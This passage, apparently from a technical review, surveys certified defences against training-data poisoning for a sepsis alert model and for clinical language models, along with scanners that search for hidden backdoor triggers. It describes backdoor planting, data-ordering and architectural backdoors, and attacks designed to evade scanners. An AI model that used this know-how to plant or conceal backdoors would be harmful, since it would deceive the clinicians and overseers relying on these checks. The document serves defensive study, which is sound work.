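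*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* extends the idea by putting the attack, the whole training run and the test into one optimization problem. Each solution the solver finds is a real attack, so the maximum damage is at least as large as the damage that attack does. The solver also proves upper bounds that no attack can exceed. When the two bounds meet, the maximum damage is known exactly, and a prediction without a certificate is vulnerable.

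The models were all linear, and the datasets had at most 320 training records. With 100 artificial data points and a one-hour limit, the solver could find the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels. For more flips, it gave a valid but inexact bound. On records of 320 people with diabetes, it found the most damaging way to alter 50 labels by a limited amount, and this alteration prevented the model's training from converging. The faster, approximate methods certified 0% of test cases in all these experiments because they work poorly on such small datasets.

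The sepsis consortium couldn't run exact certification on 50,000 records. It might still use the method on a small sample to learn which kinds of change do the most damage, and then check the full dataset for those changes.

### When only labels can change

Exact answers are much easier to get if the attacker can change only labels and the model is a very wide neural network. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, its training becomes equivalent to a simpler method called kernel regression, with a formula known as the neural tangent kernel that measures how similar two inputs are. The model's score for a patient x is then a weighted sum of the training labels:

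f(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) · yᵢ

Each label yᵢ is +1 for sepsis or −1 for no sepsis, and a positive score means an alert. The weights depend on the patients' measurements and not on the labels, so changing labels doesn't affect the weights. Flipping label i lowers the score by 2wᵢyᵢ. To find the worst attack, the developers can just sort the labels by how much they support the alert and flip the strongest ones first.

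If the score is 0.5 and the three strongest labels contribute 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, flipping them in turn lowers the score to 0.26, 0.06 and −0.10. An attacker needs three flips to suppress this alert, so the exact radius is two.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues used this approach to improve voting certificates, but it also works for a single model. On the very easy task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a single kernel model kept a certified accuracy of almost 80% with enough flipped labels to reduce that of the best vote, among ten groups, to zero. A supplier who wants to use the certificate should deliver the kernel model itself, since an ordinary network only approximates it.

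### Barriers around bad models

Taheri and colleagues use barrier certificates, which control engineers developed to prove that a machine never enters a dangerous state. In training, the state is the model's current parameters, and it counts as dangerous if the model's test accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount. The attacker may change the measurements, but not the labels, in any number of training records, each by a limited amount.

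In *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Taheri and Zamani extend the method to training that involves randomness. The barrier is a function B that gives every state a nonnegative number. B must be at most 1 − ρ where training starts and at least 1 in every dangerous state at the end. Its expected value must also not rise at any update, whatever permitted poison the attacker uses. The expected value at the end is then at most 1 − ρ, so the chance of ending in a dangerous state is also at most 1 − ρ. If B starts at 0.05, training has at least a 95% chance of not ending in a dangerous state.

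This method works for any model trained with gradients, and the researchers tested it on handwritten digits, house numbers and the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Nobody can write down a suitable B for a neural network, so the researchers train a second neural network to act as the barrier, using examples of poisoned training runs. Statistical theory then guarantees, with a stated level of confidence, that the conditions fail for at most a small share of runs drawn in the same way as the examples.

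That last step is a serious weakness against a deliberate attacker, who doesn't pick a training run at random and may look for the rare cases where the barrier fails. The certificate also covers only accuracy over the whole test set, so it doesn't protect any particular patient. It seems better suited to hospitals worried about noisy measurements than to those worried about sabotage.

### Models that keep learning

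Most of these certificates apply to one training run on one dataset. If the consortium retrains its model every month, it needs new certificates each time, and poisoned records can accumulate. An attacker who replaces two records a month stays within a radius of 10 for five months and exceeds it in the sixth, unless the developers drop old data.

When a model updates continually, an attacker can also watch how it responds and adjust the next poisoned data point. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, certify models against this kind of attack. They assume that each new data point has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker, who knows everything about the model but must choose from a limited set of values, perhaps because a filter rejects the rest.

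Suppose a system keeps a running average of a laboratory value and moves it a little towards each new result. If 1% of the results come from an attacker, and a filter rejects anything more than 10 units from the true average, the attacker can shift the expected value of the running average by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 units in the long run. Watching the system doesn't help the attacker, because the same limit applies to every poisoned result.

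For less simple cases, Bose and colleagues prove a general bound. Let ℓ(θ) be the damage when the model's parameters are θ, let θ′ be the parameters after the next update, and let λ be any function of the parameters. The long-run average damage is at most the largest value that

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

can take for any θ and any permitted poison. When the expression is added up over many updates, each λ term cancels with the one from the next update, which leaves only the damage. The hard part is choosing a λ that makes the bound small. The researchers managed this for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, with added noise or a penalty on large parameters as the defence.

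The certificate limits average damage over a long period, so damage in a single week could still be severe. It also doesn't cover an attacker whose share of the data suddenly rises, for instance because a corrupt hospital joins the consortium. The developers could reduce both risks by holding back each month's data until they have checked it, but the model would then adapt more slowly.

### Do these proofs reach language models?

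In the previous section, the vote among 500 fine-tuned language models covered 249 insertions or deletions for the median request. The methods in this section are harder to apply to language models, for different reasons.

Differential privacy has the fewest obstacles because its definition makes no assumption about the kind of model. If a supplier fine-tunes a language model privately, the bound of ln(pA / pB) / (2ε) applies to a choice between fixed options, such as which of several drugs to recommend. It also applies if the training data are comparisons between better and worse answers, as long as a "record" means one comparison. The bound shrinks as ε grows. At ε = 1, with vote shares of 90% and 10%, the certificate covers one record, far fewer than the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that were enough in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attack.

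Tracking every possible model is far less practical. For a model with a billion parameters, the method of Lorenz and colleagues would require solving two billion optimisation problems at every update. Interval bounds take much less computation, but they get looser as models grow.

Sosnin and colleagues avoid the problem by not training the language model. In one experiment, GPT-2 converted each of 40,000 film reviews into 768 numbers, and the researchers trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They used the interval bounds to reduce the noise needed for privacy, but the calculation relies on certificates that a prediction stays the same when somebody replaces training records. A hospital could use a fixed language model to convert clinical notes into numbers and a small certified classifier to decide whether to raise an alert. The proof would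 cover the hospital's labelled notes but not the language model's training data, and the system could only choose between set answers, not write advice.

Human feedback on language models also motivates Bose and colleagues, but they work out certificates only for linear classifiers. A simple scoring model that learns which of two answers people prefer can be a linear classifier, so their method might extend to that part of post-training. It wouldn't cover the next step, in which developers train the language model itself to produce answers that score well.

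## Which attacks fall outside the guarantees?

Every certificate described so far proves that f(D′, x) = f(D, x) for training sets D′ within a distance r of D. The proof no longer applies if an attacker makes more than r changes, tampers with the training procedure f, or alters the patient's data x. Even when the proof applies, the advice f(D, x) may have been wrong to begin with. An attacker can also try to make r too small to be useful. When the output is free text, it is hard to say which answers should count as equal.

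Sorting attacks by the assumption they break is more useful to a buyer than sorting them by technique. A larger certified radius protects against only some of these attacks.

### More changes than the radius covers

The guarantee can disappear abruptly as the amount of poison grows. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) measured this for bagging in *BagFlip*, with each model trained on a random sample of 100 handwritten digits. Certified accuracy was 94.5% with no poison, 61.5% when 0.53% of the training data was poisoned, and zero above 0.66%. At that level, nearly half of all samples contain at least one poisoned image, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified.

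An attack that exceeds the radius may still fail. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added artificial images designed to make a network's units output zero and stop learning. In most runs, 200 images labelled as a single digit cut accuracy from about 96% to between 86% and 88%. With 2,000 images spread over all ten digits, accuracy returned almost to normal within five passes through the data. These were single runs, but they show that the damage doesn't simply grow with the number of poisoned records.

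The best defense is to count something the attacker controls less of, such as hospitals or time periods instead of records. Wang and Feizi's Temporal Aggregation trains each model on data from a different period. If the sepsis consortium trained one model on each of 24 months and 18 of them voted for an alert, an attacker who controlled everything recorded in any six months could not suppress it. This would work well against the clerk, whose access might last only until somebody notices.

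### Poison in a part that every model shares

If all the voting models contain a common part, poison in that part can change every vote.

In Levine and Feizi's label-only version of voting, 1,000 models withstood 392 changed labels for the median photograph in CIFAR-10, but the method assumes that nobody has tampered with the images. A single network first learns from all the images, without labels, to represent a picture as a list of numbers. Each of the 1,000 voters is a simple linear classifier that uses those numbers. An attacker who can alter images could therefore poison the shared network and influence all 1,000 voters.

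The grouping also assumes that the images themselves can be trusted. The developers sort the images and assign them to groups in order, so inserting one would move all the later images to different groups. The guarantee against changed labels therefore does not cover inserted images, and it would not protect against a clerk who can change laboratory values.

The part that language models usually share is the pretrained model, and further training sometimes removes a backdoor from it. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues took backdoored classifiers trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, while one made by editing the weights disappeared after a single pass. Souly and colleagues saw similar fading in language models, but the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted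 in pretraining survived clean post-training. A hospital therefore can't count on further training to remove a backdoor.

A better defense is to start the voters from different pretrained models. Suppose 100 voters start from each of five pretrained models, and 400 of the 500 recommend drug A while the rest recommend drug B. If one pretrained model is poisoned, at most 100 votes switch, and drug A still wins by at least 300 to 200. This works only if the five models don't share the poison. Since most developers train on much the same web text, one poisoned page could reach all five.

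### Changing the process instead of the data

A trained model depends on the order of its training examples as well as their content. The one-parameter model from the previous section starts at a predicted risk of 0 and has a step size of 0.4. If it trains on one patient at a time, a patient with sepsis raises the risk to 0.40, and a patient without sepsis then lowers it to 0.24. If the same two patients come in the opposite order, the risk stays at 0 and then rises to 0.40.

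*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that changes the order of the training data but leaves every example and label unchanged. The attacker's code sits between the stored data and the training program, perhaps in the operating system or the software that shuffles the examples. It trains a small model to estimate which examples are hard for the real model, then uses the estimates to reorder the data. On CIFAR-10, changing only the order of the batches lowered accuracy from 90.5% to about 79%, and moving images between batches lowered it to between 26% and 31%. Changing the order of the batches made almost no difference for a classifier of news articles.

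Developers would notice a collapse like that, but the same method can plant a backdoor. The attacker looks for genuine images whose combined gradient is close to the one that poisoned images would produce, and feeds those to the model instead. On average, the backdoor's trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker could inspect the model and 68% when the attacker couldn't, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned images. Results varied widely between runs.

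An attacker with less control over the order of the training data does much less damage. When Li and colleagues chose only the first 100 of 60,000 digits, accuracy after five passes fell from 95.9% to 95.0%.

Levine and Feizi's voting method removes the effect of record order because the developers sort each group's records first. This protects against someone who reorders the incoming data, but not against someone who controls the training program and can skip the sorting. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that certified training offers no protection if the trainer departs from the agreed algorithm.

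Their remedy is for a customer to hire several cloud companies, divide training into short stretches, send some of the stretches to every company, and compare the models they return. Honest companies return similar models, while a company that is also training a backdoor returns one that differs noticeably. In a test where half the companies were malicious and each inserted its own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them. It assumes that the malicious companies don't cooperate or use identical backdoors. It also can't detect poison in the customer's own dataset, because every company receives the same data.

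A backdoor can be in the architecture, the plan of a network's layers and connections, which developers often copy from public code. Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a path that runs from the input image straight to a late layer. The path contributes nothing for almost all images, but when a tiny checkerboard appears in the corner, it sends large values into the later layers. With the checkerboard present, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.2% to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing.

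In the next experiment, retraining the network from scratch on photographs of faces removed the backdoors that came from poisoned data or edited weights. The architectural backdoor survived because it doesn't depend on anything the network learns, and it still cut accuracy by a factor of about eight.

Voting would not help here, since every model with that architecture contains the same path. The certificate would still be true, because the architecture is part of f and the model gives the same bad answer whether the training data is D or D′.

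The best defence against this kind of backdoor is to read the architecture's code and look for unexplained connections between the input and the later layers. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that the backdoor needs such connections. Automated checks are harder to judge because, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream benchmark includes detailed labels for these backdoors. Edits to the finished weights are easier to detect, using the signatures described earlier.

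### A stable answer can be wrong

Certified advice may be wrong even when nobody has attacked the training data, and a mistake that many hospitals share can have a large certified radius. Suppose 17 of the twenty hospitals rarely test dialysis patients for sepsis, so their records label many real cases as "no sepsis". For a dialysis patient who has sepsis, 17 models vote "no alert" and three vote "alert". The certified radius is (17 − 3 − 1) / 2 = 6.5, which rounds down to six hospitals. That is larger than the radius of five for the 15-to-5 alert in the earlier example.

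Poison already in the training data can still change the model's output if it affects more records than the certified radius covers. If 300 records are poisoned and the radius is 12 alterations, the certificate shows only that correcting any 12 of them would not change the output. Investigators who correct a few suspicious records and see no change might wrongly conclude that those records were harmless.

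Very large radii don't remove this problem. Levine and Feizi trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and certified every correct answer against changes to 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels, almost half. The model still misread 4.5% of the test images without any attack.

The best response is to have doctors from outside the consortium confirm the diagnoses in a set of test cases. The developers can then report certified accuracy on those cases, with separate figures for groups such as dialysis patients. If the test labels come from the same hospitals as the training labels, they will probably contain the same mistakes.

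### Changing the training data and the patient's data

Let x be a patient's genuine record and x̃ the same record with a backdoor's trigger added. A voting certificate for x̃ proves that

f(D′, x̃) = f(D, x̃)

The hospital, however, wants the model to give the advice it would have given for the genuine record, f(D, x). The certificate guarantees this only if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data, as Wang and Feizi acknowledge. That is plausible for an irrelevant code in the notes, but much less so for a falsely normal laboratory value, which could cause any model to miss sepsis.

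To protect against a backdoor, the certificate must also cover the record that contains the trigger. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) includes this requirement in its definition of a certified defence against backdoors. A supplier who reports high certified accuracy on ordinary test patients has therefore shown nothing about the same patients' records with a trigger added.

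A joint certificate closes this gap by proving that the prediction stays the same, f(D′, x̃) = f(D, x), for every permitted change to both the training data and the input. Zhang and colleagues' BagFlip does this by combining bagging with random noise. Each model trains on a random sample of records with some features randomly changed. The developers add the same kind of noise to the new patient's record before each model votes.

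To see how the two parts work together in a simplified case, suppose every feature is a yes-or-no answer, the noise flips each answer with 20% probability, and each model trains on 100 of the consortium's 50,000 records. Ninety percent of the models vote for an alert and 10% vote against it. The attacker has altered 50 training records and can change one answer in the patient's record.

- Changing one answer makes any particular noisy version of the patient's record at most 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely. Among models with no poisoned records, votes against the alert can therefore rise from 10% to at most 40%.
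- The chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one of the 50 altered records is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. In the worst case, all these models vote against the alert.

The total is at most 49.5%, so the alert does not change. This would cover the clerk's 50 records together with a simple trigger. But a sample of 100 would contain only about five sepsis patients, and a fifth of the answers would be false, so 90% agreement would be hard to reach.

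BagFlip's published results vary widely by dataset. When the attacker could change one pixel in each poisoned image and in the test image, BagFlip certified 96.5% of handwritten 0s and 1s with 1.5% of the training data poisoned. On two CIFAR-10 classes, it certified at most 29.2% with only 0.2% poisoned. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes and on a large malware dataset, the certified radius was almost zero.

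*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses feature partition aggregation, which divides the features, rather than the records, among the models. In the sepsis consortium, one model might see only blood pressure and heart rate, while another sees only kidney function. A trigger in one measurement could change only one vote, even if the attacker had altered that measurement in every training record. This approach is attractive for a table of measurements, but it gives each model less information about the patient. All the models would also learn from the same labels, so false labels could affect every vote.

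### Attacks on the certificate itself

An attacker can also try to remove the certificate without changing the advice. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* on certificates that cover small changes to the input. They made changes too small to see in the training images of one class, kept the correct labels, and chose the changes to move the boundary between classes closer to that class.

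The attack cut the average certified radius for photographs of ships from 0.52 to 0.06. It also cut accuracy on ships from 85.8% to 26.8%, so anyone who tested each class separately would have noticed. The attack was harder to spot in other experiments. For handwritten 8s, one version cut the average radius from 1.48 to 0.73, while accuracy on 8s fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. About a tenth of the digits are 8s, so overall accuracy would drop by less than one percentage point if accuracy on the other digits didn't change.

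These radii measure changes to the input, not to the training data, but the same idea applies to voting. The alert with 38 votes to 12 has a radius of 13. If ten poisoned records each switch one vote, the result is 28 to 22 and the radius falls to three. The patient still gets the alert, so an accuracy test would not detect the change. Suppose the hospital sends all advice with a radius below five to a senior doctor. An attacker who lowers the radius for enough patients could overwhelm the senior doctors, and the hospital might drop the rule.

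A trigger can also remove certificates on demand, as *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) shows for handwritten digits. An attempt to repair the network by deleting the least active 75% of neurons in one part of it restored certified robustness on images with the trigger to only 38.0%, compared with 90.8% on clean images.

Voting limits this kind of damage, because one inserted or deleted record can change the radius by at most 1. An attacker needs at least 10 such changes to lower a radius from 13 to 3, or to raise the radius of wrong advice by 10. The consortium could therefore record the radii for a fixed set of verified patients every time it retrains the model. A sudden fall for one group of patients would be a reason to investigate, even if accuracy had not changed.

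### Advice in free text

Voting needs a fixed list of answers, which free text doesn't have. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* illustrates this with two versions of a laboratory instruction, one beginning with "Add 2.3g" of a chemical and the other with "Pipette 2.2g" of a slightly different one. The verb is the first thing to change and may matter little, but changing a single digit could ruin the experiment. The amount is also several tokens long, so no single token's certificate covers it.

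If any difference in wording counts as a failure, the guarantee covers only a few changes to the preference data. With plain voting among 20 models, nine changes were enough to remove the guarantee for the first token in 54% to 90% of replies, depending on the model.

The researchers also tried letting the models write whole phrases before voting. This is faster, but harmless differences in wording split the vote. Suppose 40 of 100 models write "Give 5 mg", 35 write "Administer 5 mg" and 25 write "Give 50 mg". The leading phrase is five votes ahead, so its radius is two. If the developers count votes for the dose instead, 5 mg wins by 75 to 25 and the radius is at least 24.

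For medical advice, the best approach is to have each voting model fill in a form with fields for the drug, dose and timing, and to certify each field. A doctor could then see which details have a guarantee. If another language model extracts the fields from free text, poisoned training data in that model could affect every vote. The explanation accompanying the form would have no certificate, and a persuasive but false one might lead a doctor to override a correct dose.

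Guarantees for groups of replies are much stronger than those for individual replies, but they don't show which replies are safe. One of the models could resist a specified harmful text against nine changes for an average of about 23 tokens with a collective certificate for 100 prompts, compared with about nine when each reply had its own.

### What this means for the two models

The sepsis model is small, learns from a known set of records and has only two possible outputs. The consortium can deal with most of these attacks by organising the vote carefully, repeating the training and checking diagnoses. Its hardest problems are mistakes that many hospitals share and false data about the current patient. For a language model that advises clinicians, the largest gap is the pretrained model, which a hospital's own certificates don't cover.

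| What the attack exploits | Sepsis model | Language model that advises clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Too many changes | Vote by hospital to cover a corrupt hospital, and by month to cover a misused account | Certify the fine-tuning data, where radii can reach a few hundred examples |
| A shared component | Train from scratch on the hospitals' own records | Use several pretrained models, although they may share poisoned web text |
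| The training process | Repeat the whole run and read the architecture's code | Repeat the fine-tuning, but rely on the supplier's evidence for pretraining |
| A wrong starting point | Test on independently confirmed diagnoses, by patient group | Have clinicians review answers to realistic questions |
| Changes to the input as well | Consider a joint certificate for a few altered measurements | Treat triggers in notes and prompts as uncovered |
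| The certificate itself | Track radii for verified patients after each retraining | Do the same for fixed choices, such as which drug to give |
| Free text | Not a problem with two possible outputs | Certify the drug and dose as separate fields, and treat the rest as uncertified |

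## How well do searches for hidden triggers work?

A hospital that downloads a language model gets the weights but rarely the training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so in adversarial evaluation, testers search for an input that makes the model misbehave.

Testers can't try every input when they search for hidden triggers. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 3 × 10²² different sequences of just five tokens, so testers need clues from the model about where to look.

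### Working backwards from a wrong answer

Trigger inversion uses gradients to change a model's input until the model gives a chosen wrong answer. The tester keeps the model's parameters fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust them.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, among the seminal defences against backdoors. For each class t, it looks for a patch that minimises

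Σ L(f((1 − m) · xᵢ + m · Δ), t) + λ · |m|

Here the xᵢ are clean images, the mask m marks which pixels to replace, and Δ holds the replacement pixels. The first term is small if the patch makes the model put every image in class t. The second term penalises large patches, and λ balances the two.

The tester then compares the patch sizes. Suppose a traffic-sign model has 43 classes, and the smallest patch that works covers 80 to 120 pixels for 42 of them but only 9 for the last. A planted sticker would explain the difference, because training on it teaches the model to assign images from any other class to the attacker's class when the sticker is present. The tester can add the recovered patch to new images to confirm that it works.

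Repeating the search for every class is slow. K-Arm, a later method, concentrates on the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99%.

False alarms are harder to avoid, because natural features such as the tennis ball mentioned earlier can act as triggers even in clean models. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. A method called Ex-Ray checks whether a recovered patch changes the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes, and dismisses the patch if it does. This raised the accuracy of one scanner by between 17% and 41%.

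The sepsis model would be hard to scan this way. It has only two possible outputs, which is too few classes to compare, and the smallest change that suppresses an alert may be a normal blood test result, which should suppress it. The consortium could run the same search on versions of the model that were each trained without one hospital's records. If suppressing the alert takes a much larger change when a particular hospital is left out, that hospital's records are worth examining.

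### From pixels to words

A gradient can guide small changes to a pixel's brightness, but it doesn't lead directly to a new sentence because words can't be changed by small amounts. PICCOLO, one of the methods that Reese and colleagues describe, gets around this by replacing the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which the search can adjust smoothly.

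A search for a trigger may produce a blend of thousands of words that nobody could type. DBS gradually narrows the search to a single word, because narrowing it too early would leave it stuck on a real word that has little effect. PICCOLO checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words, so it doesn't need to find the exact trigger.

Researchers usually score detectors that search for hidden triggers by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. PICCOLO reached about 0.9 on 3,839 models that classify or label text, roughly half of them backdoored.

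Models that write free text are harder to search because the tester doesn't know which output the attacker wants. BAIT searches for the output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to assign a very high probability to each next word once it has the first, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and looks for a continuation that stays highly probable after many unrelated prompts. Its average AUC on language models was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. But BAIT relies on the output being a fixed sentence, so it might miss a backdoor that plays down a patient's symptoms in different words each time.

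### Comparing weights and watching activations

Some detectors judge a model from statistics about its weights, without searching for a trigger. To build one, researchers train many models, plant backdoors in about half of them, and train a classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart. Checking a new model then takes very little computation.

The order of the weights can hide the pattern. If two neurons swap places along with their connections, the model behaves exactly as before, but its list of weights looks different. Sorting the weights first raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a set of traffic-sign classifiers, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for another set of image models.

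The sepsis consortium could use this method because its models are small enough for it to train a few hundred of them. It would have to copy the real training settings closely, because Reese and colleagues found that many detectors are extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate. The classifier would also produce only a suspicion score, not a trigger that anyone could test.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model's internal units compute for an input. It can run while the model is in use and alert staff when an input seems to have set off a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes with an AUC above 0.99 on deliberately backdoored language models, including some trained on examples that did not reveal the trigger. According to the paper, the signal may differ in other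 model families, or if an attacker trains the backdoor to evade a known probe.

Detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily make it possible to control the behavior it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

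### What TrojAI found

Much of this work comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2020. In each round, NIST and its partners trained both clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to be tested on unseen models. Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion results for three teams, and the table shows the best of these in selected rounds.

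| Task of the scanned models | Years | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 2020–21 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 2021 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Answering questions about a text | 2021 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | 2022–23 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Detecting malicious apps | 2023 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Generating text | 2024 | 1.00 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.92 can still miss many backdoored models. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a tester who accepts false alarms on 5% of clean models will catch only about 63% of backdoored ones.

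The perfect score for language models is surprising, because the same report describes these models as an unsolved security challenge and traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. The score was probably perfect because the round was fairly easy. Every planted trigger had to work more than 95% of the time to qualify, and the programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters.

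The evaluators also tried the four best detectors, which all had perfect scores, on 12 language models that had failed to qualify because their triggers worked less often. Performance varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker may be content with a weak backdoor, since suppressing half of the sepsis alerts for a group of patients would do great harm.

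Small changes to the poisoned data also affected how well probes worked. Their average AUC at the model's best layer was 0.998 when the attacker's text always came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it came at a random point after the trigger.

Reese and colleagues conclude from the programme that detectors easily overfit to the models they learn from, and that a method for images often fails on text without much extra work. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. Even when a scan finds a backdoor, nobody can yet remove it and be certain that the model is clean, so a hospital that can retrain its model from trusted data should do that instead.

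### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner that needs neither the trigger nor a collection of backdoored models to learn from. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise their training data, including poisoned examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often respond by reciting poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner then collects pieces of text that keep recurring and places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts. It gives the candidate a score averaged over those prompts:

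score(x) = average of [γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D]

A measures how much attention the model directs from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, and so how strongly the candidate influences its processing of the other words. H measures how unpredictable the output is, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance. A real trigger tends to lower A, H and D because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and switches to the attacker's output. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

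Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed hateful phrase (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

The 88% result is narrower than it appears because all 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were also poisoned, which gave the models plenty to memorise. The fine-tuning attacks by Souly and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned examples, and a model might not reproduce those as readily.

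The last step also requires some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. To recognise the insecure code, the researchers used a program that finds security flaws. A hospital would need an equivalent test for harmful medical advice, which is much harder to write.

A backdoor that responds to a topic may leak very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-phrase models, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family. The Harry Potter experiment did not use the whole scanner, but it suggests that a backdoor triggered by a diagnosis could be much harder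 to find than one triggered by a strange string.

### What access to the weights adds

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the company's scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that customers reach only through a supplier's interface. Testers with the files (white-box access) can calculate gradients, read activations and compare weights, while those limited to queries see only what the model writes and perhaps how probable each word was.

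*The Trigger in the Haystack* compares its new scanner with ICLScan, which needs only queries and looks for models that pick up a dummy backdoor from their prompt unusually easily. On the four model families where the researchers ran both methods, the new scanner caught 31 of 36 backdoored models and ICLScan caught 13. ICLScan caught that many only when its prompts contained the exact phrase the attacker had chosen. The comparison gives only a rough idea of how much access matters, because the methods also differ in other ways and the researchers designed the new scanner themselves.

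White-box access to a model does not automatically reveal the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, distinguishes finding examples that set off the backdoor from working out the rule behind them. In one experiment, the backdoor responded only when several strings all appeared together. Kaneko used PICCOLO to propose likely triggers, labelled them by whether the backdoored model responded, and trained a second model on the labelled examples to predict which inputs would set off the backdoor.

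With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the attacker's own labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. Inversion therefore works less well as the trigger gets more complicated, and a medical trigger could easily combine a drug, an age group and a diagnosis.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a problem closer to the one a hospital faces, in which the tester knows the harmful action and wants to find the circumstances that lead to it, such as a particular year. Their tools, which use the model's internal features, found the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

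### Attackers who expect a search

An attacker who knows how a scanner works can design the backdoor to avoid it. GRASP, an attack that one of the TrojAI teams developed, changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that following the gradient no longer leads to the trigger. It evaded gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective.

Microsoft's scanner benefits from a similar weakness in ordinary backdoors, which often respond to part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use extra training to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, but they did not measure how much this would reduce detection.

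*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to escape detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoors themselves. The searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, whether or not it has been poisoned.

Reese and colleagues note that jailbreaks tend to work across different models, while backdoors are specific to one model. A tester who finds a suspicious prompt should therefore try it on unrelated models. If it works on all of them, it is probably a jailbreak, although models trained on the same poisoned web pages could share a backdoor too.

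### Testing the searchers

When a search finds nothing, the hospital needs to know how often that search would have found a real backdoor. To measure this, one group can plant backdoors in some copies of a model, and a second group can look for them without knowing which copies are clean. TrojAI did this on a large scale for automatic detectors.

Such exercises can also test whether people understand what a search has found. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 contest in which the organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier and kept four of them secret from competitors. A hundred people then looked at each recovered trigger and picked what it showed from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For the entry that came second, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture and 3% an apple.

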